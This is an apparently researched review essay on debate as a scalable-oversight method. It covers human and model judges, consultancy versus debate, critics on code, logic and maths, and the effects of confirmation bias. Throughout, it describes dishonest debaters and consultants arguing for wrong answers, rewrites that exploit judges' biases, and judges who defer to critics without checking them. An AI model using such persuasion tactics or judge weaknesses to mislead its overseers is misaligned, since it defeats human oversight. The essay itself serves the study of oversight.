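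### Experiments with critiques of open-ended work

Much recent research still depends on a recorded answer, even when it doesn't use QuALITY. Carro and colleagues ran debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, but their judges still had to identify the debater with the correct answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a way of training a strong model with critiques from a weaker one. The strong model revises its answer after reading each critique, and the method keeps the critique only if

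r_out × r_rub = 1

Here r_out is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and r_rub is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance for revision; each is 0 otherwise. Nobody could compute r_out for the council's report. Using r_rub alone would let through a critique that seems helpful but makes the report worse.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) studies video captions, which are open-ended text. Annotators critique the captions, and each critique must be accurate, identify every error and explain how to fix it. To find out how much each property matters, the researchers use language models to make good critiques worse in one respect at a time. The same design could work for reports, although completeness is easier to check for captions because the annotator can watch the video.

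Research papers are more like the council's report, because no answer key gives the score a paper deserves. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small feasibility study of a paper that had been reviewed for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Four people rated the paper with the help of one AI-written critique. Separately, an AI system read the four original human critiques and inferred a rating from each.

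| Source of the ratings | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 |
| Four people using the same AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |
| AI system reading the four human critiques | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 7.0 |

With the AI critique, the average rating fell by only half a point, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from five points to one. The ratings don't show whether the critique helped all four people see the paper's real quality or whether they simply adopted the opinion of the critique they had all read, a risk of anchoring that the researchers acknowledge.

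The AI system's ratings suggest that a critique may not convey its writer's verdict. One reviewer had given the paper a 3, but the lowest rating the system inferred was 6. A study of one paper can't show how common either problem is.

### Measuring success without an answer key

Researchers can test judges on open-ended work by inserting a known mistake into a good report and recording how often a debate leads the judge to find it. They also need unaltered reports, because a judge who objected to everything would catch every planted error. But the unaltered reports may contain mistakes that the researchers missed. If 30% of them have a serious error, a perfect judge would appear to have a 30% false alarm rate.

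A more basic weakness is that people plant only errors they can think of. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, including some that no person would make. A judge who misses planted errors will probably miss the ones left by training too, but finding every planted error doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch those.

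Expert panels can assess real work, so nobody has to invent mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. Debate succeeds if it brings the non-experts' verdicts closer to the experts'. But the experts may disagree, and if they share a bias, the experiment will reward judges for adopting it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, so a panel of them might have marked down a report that correctly denied its existence. A panel also can't show whether debate works on questions too hard for the experts.

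Experts who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but can say that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI system's performance. In the simplest case, each question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and an expert rules out one of the wrong answers at random. If experts rule out the system's answer in a share q of cases, then

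accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four possible answers and q = 10%, the system's accuracy is 70%. This calculation doesn't require a full answer key, but it still assumes a list of candidates with exactly one correct answer. It could help with difficult diagnoses, but not with the council's report.

Some of the missing answers become known later. Researchers can check forecasts against what happens, and Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended. An experiment's result doesn't depend on how persuasive a report about it was. But outcomes are a noisy measure of reasoning, because a careful forecast can turn out wrong by chance. If debate raised the accuracy of judges' forecasts from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 resolved questions with debate and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the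 improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

Many outcomes can never be observed. A council that adopts the charge, for example, won't learn what would have happened without it. In AI safety, waiting for the outcome may also be too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anybody finds the mistake.

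Models can also compete without any outside standard. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes this for open-ended tasks with no trusted answers. The method collects the results of adversarial critiques and ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and sets

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Such a ranking can show which model wins most often, but not whether its answers are true. If every model makes the same mistake and none detects it, the ranking does not change.

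Researchers can also check whether verdicts change with things that shouldn't matter. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about who committed the crime in detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit biases in judgement, for example by adding jargon or length. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way, so unscreened rewrites would probably have a smaller effect.

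Researchers can measure this shift without a known correct answer, such as the culprit in each detective story. They could rewrite one side of a debate about the council's report in a different style and see whether the verdicts change. A large shift would show that judges were responding to style, while a small one would be more reassuring, although judges who ignore style can still share a mistaken view of the report.

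## A judge who starts at even odds

Judges in hidden-passage tasks start with almost no evidence for either answer. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before anyone had argued, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. Judges start near even odds partly because the researchers assign the two answers at random, so an expert's defense of one is no evidence for it. The stories are also fiction, so the judge has no opinion about what happened in them.

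Overseers of real AI systems will seldom start at 50%. They will usually know that the system is right more often than not, and they may have views of their own. Suppose a debate gives a judge enough evidence to move from even odds to 84% for the correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 5.25. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence would move a judge who began at 10% to only 37%, and that judge would still choose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues say they did not test the effects of strong existing views or of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

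### How the coin flip handicaps the consultant

Judges were right in 74% of human consultancies, but in only 60% of those with a dishonest consultant. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, since 60% and 88% average 74%. This fits Michael and colleagues' statement that judges did much better when a human consultant argued for the correct answer.

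Now suppose that the consultant picks its own side and is right in a share *a* of cases. The judge's accuracy becomes

0.88a + 0.60(1 − a)

If the consultant is right 90% of the time (*a* = 90%), the judge's accuracy under consultancy is 85%, close to the 84% for debate. The two are equal when the consultant is right about 86% of the time. Debate's ten-point advantage therefore depends on using a coin flip to decide whether the consultant argues for the right answer.

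The calculation assumes that exactly half of the 96 consultants were honest. The 85% would become 88% if 45% of them had been honest, and 83% if 55% had been. The calculation also assumes that the questions an expert gets wrong are no harder to judge than the rest.

The least realistic assumption is that a judge would treat an expert who is usually right like one whose side was chosen at random. A judge who knew that the expert was right 90% of the time could always agree with the expert and score 90%, which is better than either procedure. If debate verdicts are right 84% of the time, a verdict against the expert would lower the probability that the expert is right only from 90% to 63%, so the judge should still agree with the expert.

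With GPT-4 as the consultant, the same calculation gives the opposite result, because judges did better when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). A GPT-4 that was right 90% of the time would lower judges' accuracy from about 80% to 75%. But an expert that picks the wrong side itself believes what it says, so the judge may have no clumsy lie to notice.

Michael and colleagues used the coin flip to give the judge the same 50/50 starting point in both procedures, and they acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. Their comparison shows that an opponent helps a judge deal with an expert who can't be trusted at all, but not that a developer with a mostly accurate system would get more correct verdicts from debate.

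### Catching the wrong answers

For training, the total number of correct verdicts matters less than how the judge treats wrong answers. A judge who agrees with everything rewards wrong answers as much as right ones, so the model can't learn from the reward which answers are right. The table applies the New York rates to 1,000 questions, assuming the expert picks the right answer on 900 of them. It also assumes that the judge of a debate doesn't know which answer the expert prefers, and so is right 84% of the time whether the expert is right or wrong.

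| Procedure | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 900 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Consultancy, expert picks the side | 792 | 60 | 85% | 5% |
| Debate | 756 | 84 | 84% | 2% |

Debate has the lowest accuracy but catches the most wrong answers. It also gives the model the strongest incentive to be right. In consultancy, a right answer wins 88% of the time and a wrong one 40%, a gap of 48 points, compared with 68 points in debate. However, debate rejects 144 right answers, while consultancy rejects 108. Someone who wants a single piece of advice is probably better off just trusting the model, but a developer who wants to improve the model has good reason to prefer debate.

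The experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* support this argument, at least for judges that are language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the expert on nine sets of questions, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The researchers compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one copy of the expert argued for the answer it preferred and a second copy had to argue against that answer. The expert's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions that included images.

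On every type of task, judges sided with the expert at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. This made open consultancy more accurate overall on the hidden-text questions. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. As in the table above, however, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate when the expert was wrong, and slightly less accurate when the expert was right.

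For this comparison, the researchers reused their sessions with assigned sides, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The judges therefore had no particular reason to trust the expert, and a judge who knew the expert's record might have agreed with it even more often.

The researchers also checked whether an expert's own mistakes are harder to catch than assigned ones. Judges were about equally accurate with both kinds of consultant when the consultant was right, but less accurate when it had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one. The researchers' explanation is that a strong model tends to err on difficult questions, while a coin flip assigns wrong answers to easy questions too. The table's figure of 60 wrong answers caught with consultancy is therefore probably too high. The figure of 84 for debate may also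 be too high, since hard questions are harder to debate.

### Open consultancy with human judges

There is much less evidence about people. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used human judges and a recent model, but it doesn't fill this gap because the researchers chose which side the consultant argued.

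In a small attempt of their own, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and knew it was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

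Participants who saw no arguments were right 69% of the time, and those who read both sides were right 73% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it. Reading both arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). The team hadn't planned that comparison, but it matches the result with model judges.

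Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work against a model that deceives competently, or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

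### When both debaters prefer the same answer

In open debate, the second debater must oppose the expert even if it agrees with the expert's answer. The researchers who ran the Gemini experiments suggest letting both debaters choose which answer to defend, even if they choose the same one. They think this might make judges more accurate.

An image-classification experiment from 2026 offers a practical argument against requiring debaters to disagree. The requirement is easy to enforce when a question has two listed answers, but for a general problem, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two answers differ in substance. Building a crude measure of similarity into training could have unexpected effects. The experimenters argue that debaters would still have a reason to be honest without the requirement, because a debater who picks a wrong answer can lose to one who picks the right answer.

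The results also show a problem with letting agents choose which answer to defend. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from four of the image's 36 squares. Two agents took turns choosing the squares, and each named a digit. Each agent's score was the probability the judge gave its own digit minus the probability it gave the other agent's. When both named the same digit at the start, their scores were zero whatever they revealed, so neither had any reason to pick useful squares. The judge was right only about 58% of the time, slightly worse than with random squares, even though the first agent had named the correct digit about 90% of the time.

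The experimenters fixed this by having the second agent name its digit only after all the squares were visible. The first agent then had to prepare for any rival answer, and the judge's accuracy rose to 88% with one move per agent and 81% with two. The problem also disappeared when the judge could see which digits the agents had named, but mainly because the judge learned to accept the first agent's answer.

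A human judge would see that the debaters agreed and could treat the agreement as evidence, but that evidence is weak if the copies share blind spots. Requiring the second copy to look for faults, as in proposer-critic debate, at least makes it examine the answer.

### What fiction rules out

Using fiction has the advantage that judges are unlikely to know the answers already. In 2022, Sam Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, on both QuALITY and MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. They thought that careful questioning of the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when the person didn't consult the model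 at all.

They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If someone knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right on 75% of the others, together they would score 82.5% without evaluating any arguments. This strategy stops working once the model can answer every question the person can. It also can't work on an unfamiliar story, and on QuALITY the reanalysis found no link between the amount of questioning and accuracy. A hidden-passage judge who chooses correctly has therefore usually learned something from the experts.

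### Judges with views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges who do have opinions. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. They had reference sources to cite, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, one copy argued for an assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and judges gave their answer before and after each one.

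| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Final accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the difference for sceptical judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

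Most of that damage came from dishonest consultants contradicting judges who had been right. In those sessions, 60% of mainstream judges gave up the correct answer, compared with 39% of sceptical ones. One possible reason is that people who trust the scientific consensus also tend to trust an AI that cites papers.

These results are weaker evidence about firmly held false beliefs than the group labels suggest. The sceptical judges began only two to four points behind the mainstream ones, so judges' general views about the disease did little to predict whether they were right about a given claim. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, which someone who believes in masks could easily get wrong.

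Debate corrected wrong answers less often when judges had been more confident at the start. It corrected 62% of initial errors when the judge's confidence was below 40%, 50% at moderate confidence, and 33% when the judge had been at least 70% sure. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident errors, though the difference from debate could be chance. Debate more clearly helped judges keep correct answers. Among confident judges who started out right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 27% after a consultancy.

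Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to repeat the earlier calculation. Their judges were right about 84% of the time with honest consultants and 37% with dishonest ones. If a consultant chose its own side and was right only 70% of the time, judges would be right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate. If it was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise to 79%. The case for debate on real claims, as on stories, therefore rests on catching errors. Judges would still catch only 37% of the consultant's mistakes, compared with about 70% in debate if debate worked equally well on either side.

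The team also tested GPT-4o and other language models as judges, and used only model judges for a separate set of claims about climate. In debates about COVID-19, models given a human-like background and set of beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without them. A model may have learned the answer in training, so its score doesn't measure only what it gained from the debate.

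### Judges who know what the system thinks

A judge with no opinion on a question may still know or guess which answer the AI system prefers. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful system is aligned can assume the system will say it is. Recchia and colleagues call the resulting bias an implicit consultancy effect, because it is as if the judge had heard from the consultant before the debate started.

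Their main experiment shows how hard it can be to undo that influence. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each. The questions again covered law and Lojban, and added surgery. Participants gave a starting probability, read an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help check its answer.

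The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't (p = 0.19). Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people offered $15 for each correct answer.

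Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They think participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not it bore on the final answer. This is plausible, but the questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also be ones on which a web search misleads people who have never seen its answer. A group that did the same research without seeing the answer would help separate these explanations. The study had only ten such people, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so their average of 73% is weak evidence.

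The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), cautions that the null results apply only to the simple methods tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. In this experiment, time, money and an internet connection weren't enough to make people open-minded again. But nobody heard an opponent attack GPT-4's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would fail. A hidden-passage experiment could test whether hearing an opponent is enough, by telling judges before the debate which answer a usually reliable model chose.

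### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, such as "mirror life", and balanced the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to give the wrong answer to a question about American policy towards them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers over three rounds of at most 100 words each. The study collected 507 human judgements, and each participant judged only one session, so nothing they learned from one debate could affect their judgement of another.

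Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, p = 0.028), while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain is encouraging, but the debate group started lower. More than half of its improvement only brought it up to the 50% expected from guessing, and the consultancy group started at about that level. With 92 people, the debate group's final accuracy is also compatible with chance, and it is far below the 84% that judges reached on stories.

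Another group of judges watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the change wasn't statistically significant. A confirmed gain would be valuable because it would mean that judges had revised the underlying belief.

The researchers also ran the debates with language models as judges, using instructions to give each model a true or false belief. Debate often reinforced the false beliefs. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Consultancy corrected more of Claude Sonnet 4's false beliefs than debate did, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 75% when it started with a true belief.

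These models probably did not hold beliefs the way a person does. They were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model which kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction without weighing the arguments at all.

They suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. The human results fit this, since most participants knew little about the topics. The drop in corrections among the more confident COVID-19 judges fits it too. If they are right, a story the judge has never read is close to the best case for debate, because the judge lacks all the information and has no belief to give up.

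## Debate when the judge sees the same material

An expert can help a judge with retrieval or verification. Retrieval means supplying material the judge is missing, such as the sentence about the invoice in *The Cool War*. Verification means helping the judge check material it already has. For example, a critic might point to the line where a program fails when the judge has the whole program but hasn't noticed the fault.

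Hidden-passage debates mix retrieval with verification, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it. Letting the judge read the passage separates them. If debate works mainly by retrieval, its advantage over an unaided judge should disappear, because the judge already has the passage. Debate may even lower accuracy, since half the arguments are misleading. If debate works by verification, some advantage should remain, and it should be largest where the debaters notice errors that the judge misses.

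When debate doesn't help a judge who sees the same material, that is evidence against verification only if the debaters could have helped. Two copies of a model are no better at reasoning than a third copy that judges them, and debate can't help much if the judge would get nearly every question right alone. A fair test therefore needs debaters who are better than the judge at the task and questions that the judge often gets wrong.

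### Early null results

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments on QuALITY in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. Debates had one turn in the first experiment and two in the second. The judges could skim the story but didn't have time to read it all. Accuracy did not improve significantly in either experiment.

A year later, judges who couldn't see the story reached 84% accuracy in the New York debates. That contrast seems to favour retrieval, but the New York debates could also run for more turns, the judges could ask questions, and many of the debaters had trained on a university debate team. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

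Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues also tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. They spent a few weeks trying to raise a model's accuracy on several datasets above what it scored alone, but it didn't work. A team member later gave two reasons. Models weaker than GPT-4 were poor judges of any debate. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript mostly added noise on questions that GPT-4 could already answer, and the debaters couldn't produce valid arguments on the questions it couldn't answer.

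GPT-4 was both debater and judge, so there was no reasoning gap between them, and this failure is weak evidence about verification. The team member proposed a better test, in which a future, stronger model would debate in front of GPT-4 with nothing hidden, on questions where the stronger model did much better than GPT-4 alone. If GPT-4 still didn't improve, the team member would count that as evidence against debate.

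### Nine sets of questions

A Google DeepMind team ran the first broad test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and gave the judge two possible answers per question.

Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge. They were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In five others, everyone saw the same question and there was no text to hide:

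- MMLU, which covers school and college subjects
- GSM8K, which has school maths problems, here with short programs as the candidate solutions
- PrOntoQA, which has logic puzzles
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common falsehoods
- GPQA in its ordinary form

The ninth task, MMMU, asked college-level questions about images that everyone could see.

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for assigned answers over three rounds, and each of the four judges also answered the questions unaided. The table compares debate with the unaided judge.

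| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | better | worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference on them (p = 0.11). But debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on every type of task.

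In the hidden-text tasks, debate seems to help by retrieving information from the article for the judge. Every judge strong enough to follow a debate gained from it, but all four, even the weakest, did better still when they read the article themselves.

The most useful evidence on questions with nothing hidden comes from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to judge. The DeepMind team describes debate's benefit for these judges as small or absent. Even the improvement for GPT-3.5 is doubtful, because it is one result out of four, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

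GPQA comes closest to a matched pair, because the same questions appear with and without a hidden text. In the hidden-text version, the debaters can read and quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer. In the ordinary version, nobody sees the explanation. Differences in subject matter therefore can't explain a difference between the two results. However, the explanation also gives the debaters answers they might otherwise get wrong, so if debate helps more when they have it, the cause could be better-informed debaters rather than the hidden text. A third version, in which debaters could read the explanation but not quote it, would help separate these effects. The study's significance tests pool all the tasks of a type, so they don't test the GPQA pair separately.

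### Where judges fail when nothing is hidden

The study's strongest evidence comes from its transcripts. The team read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, saw everything the debaters saw but chose the wrong answer. Half of them used puzzles from PrOntoQA, which give some facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and some rules, then ask whether a conclusion follows. The debaters defend two chains of reasoning, and in one of them the researchers have reversed some statements by changing "is" to "is not" or vice versa. The judge has everything it needs to check each step.

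In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this information. Logical errors were rare in the hidden-passage studies.

The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Two came from weak arguments by the honest debater and two from an inattentive judge. One was a logical error, and one came from a dispute that needed outside information to settle.

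These 24 debates show that a debate can expose the decisive flaw without helping the judge, though the sample is small, covers only two tasks, and includes only the judge's failures. This problem is rare in hidden-passage tasks, because the decisive quote is usually easy to understand once somebody has found it.

The DeepMind team remains optimistic and suggests that the judges may be the problem. Language models are trained and tested mainly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. The team tried changing the judge's instructions, but showing it up to six worked examples didn't significantly help. Asking it to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made it less accurate, possibly because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

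### A critic for code and logic

Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models and changed the judge's task. In their proposer-critic debates, the judge sees the problem and the proposer's complete solution and decides whether the solution is correct, rather than choosing between two listed answers. After the critic's first statement, both models speak for two more rounds.

The problems included 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+, which has tests that determine whether a program is right. The other 120 were visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In every pairing, the debaters were better at solving the problems than the judge. The largest gap was on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. This setup is close to the test the member of Khan's team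 had asked for.

The researchers score judges by macro-F1. For each of two categories, correct solutions and incorrect ones, they calculate

F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m)

where c is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in the category, f is the number it wrongly puts there, and m is the number it leaves out by mistake. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are correct and a judge accepts everything. Its accuracy is 60.8%, which sounds respectable. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

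On code and logic tasks, debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 but remained highly significant.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which the same researchers updated in June 2026, adds three pairings of debater and judge on competition mathematics. The table gives their macro-F1 scores, with the debater named first. In the "answer only" column, the judge sees the proposed solution but no arguments about it, which is the closest condition to an unaided judge. The last column gives the change in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to full debate, in percentage points.

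| Task and models | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
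| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

The researchers count five successes in these eight rows by comparing debate with consultancy. In maths, consultancy made every judge do worse than it did with the answer alone, because the proposer's explanations persuaded it to accept wrong solutions. Compared with the answer alone, debate on maths didn't help the gpt-oss judge, lowered the smallest Qwen judge's score by 5 points, and raised the larger Qwen pairing's score by 5 points rather than about 15. The three successes in code and logic remain under this comparison, with gains of 15 to 19 points.

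A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judges learned nothing. Macro-F1 tends to be higher when a judge divides its verdicts evenly. If half the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them, but about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Since consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, debate could look better for this reason alone.

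The researchers tested this objection on the larger Qwen pairing's code results by scoring random judges that accepted solutions as often as the real ones did, 79.0% of the time in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. The random judges scored 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points observed with the real judges. Debate also significantly improved accuracy in all five rows that the researchers count as successes, which answers the objection too, although the gains are smaller on this measure.

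### What separates success from failure

Most of the improvement in code and logic came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. On code, for example, a critic could offer an input that made the program fail. This is a clear case of verification, because the judge already had the program and needed help to see what was wrong with it.

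Elasky and colleagues propose that a debate helps only when two things are true:

1. The critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the answer alone.
2. The judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check, and doesn't simply accept it as testimony.

The critic's advantage was slightly negative for gpt-oss on code and less than one point for the smallest Qwen judge, and neither pairing gained anything there. In all five pairings, the larger model was better at checking solutions (76–91% accuracy) than at producing them (60–74% solved), so the missing gains can't be explained by the more obvious possibility that it was no better at checking than at solving. A debater can therefore be good at finding faults and still not help a judge that finds them equally well.

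The team reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78–100% of their correct verdicts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the participants had said.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings. If the critic's advantage were unrelated to success, the three successful pairings would have the three largest advantages by chance one time in ten. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the data can't show whether one alone would be enough. The researchers call their rule a well-supported hypothesis within these experiments. They note that every problem had an exact answer, and leave research proposals and other open-ended work for later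 tests.

In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. The DeepMind team likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. Under the original theory, longer debates should help when each round narrows the dispute, as in the prime-counting example. Here the debaters argued freely, with no rule requiring them to split a disputed claim into parts. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format.

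### Checking the critic or trusting it

It is less certain that the successful judges were verifying anything. In those three pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's, and a judge that always copied the critic's opinion would match the critic's score exactly.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. A judge that only copied the critic would score 100% and 0%, so this judge wasn't only copying. Part of the drop in recall must come from difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong about hard problems.

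The researchers conclude in the update that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" a better classifier, despite instructions to check for themselves. This seems to conflict with their transcript review, which found that the same judges did their own work in nearly all their correct verdicts. The two findings can be partly reconciled, because a judge may work through a problem, reach no firm view, and then adopt the critic's. The published rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a judge checked the critic and was still wrong.

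It matters a lot for oversight which of these is happening, because a judge that checks objections can benefit from a critic it doesn't trust, while a judge that defers is only as reliable as the critic. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said that the procedure sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight has to test the adversarial case. That criticism seems right. The judge could see the material in these experiments, but the critics were giving their honest opinion. In the hidden-passage debates, one side always argued for a wrong answer, and judges still did well.

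In an inexpensive follow-up, researchers could secretly instruct the critic to attack some correct solutions and approve some wrong ones. If the judge's accuracy fell no further than it does when the critic makes honest mistakes on equally hard problems, that would indicate that the judge was checking the critic's claims. If accuracy fell much further, the gains in the table would be evidence for the value of good critics rather than the value of debate.

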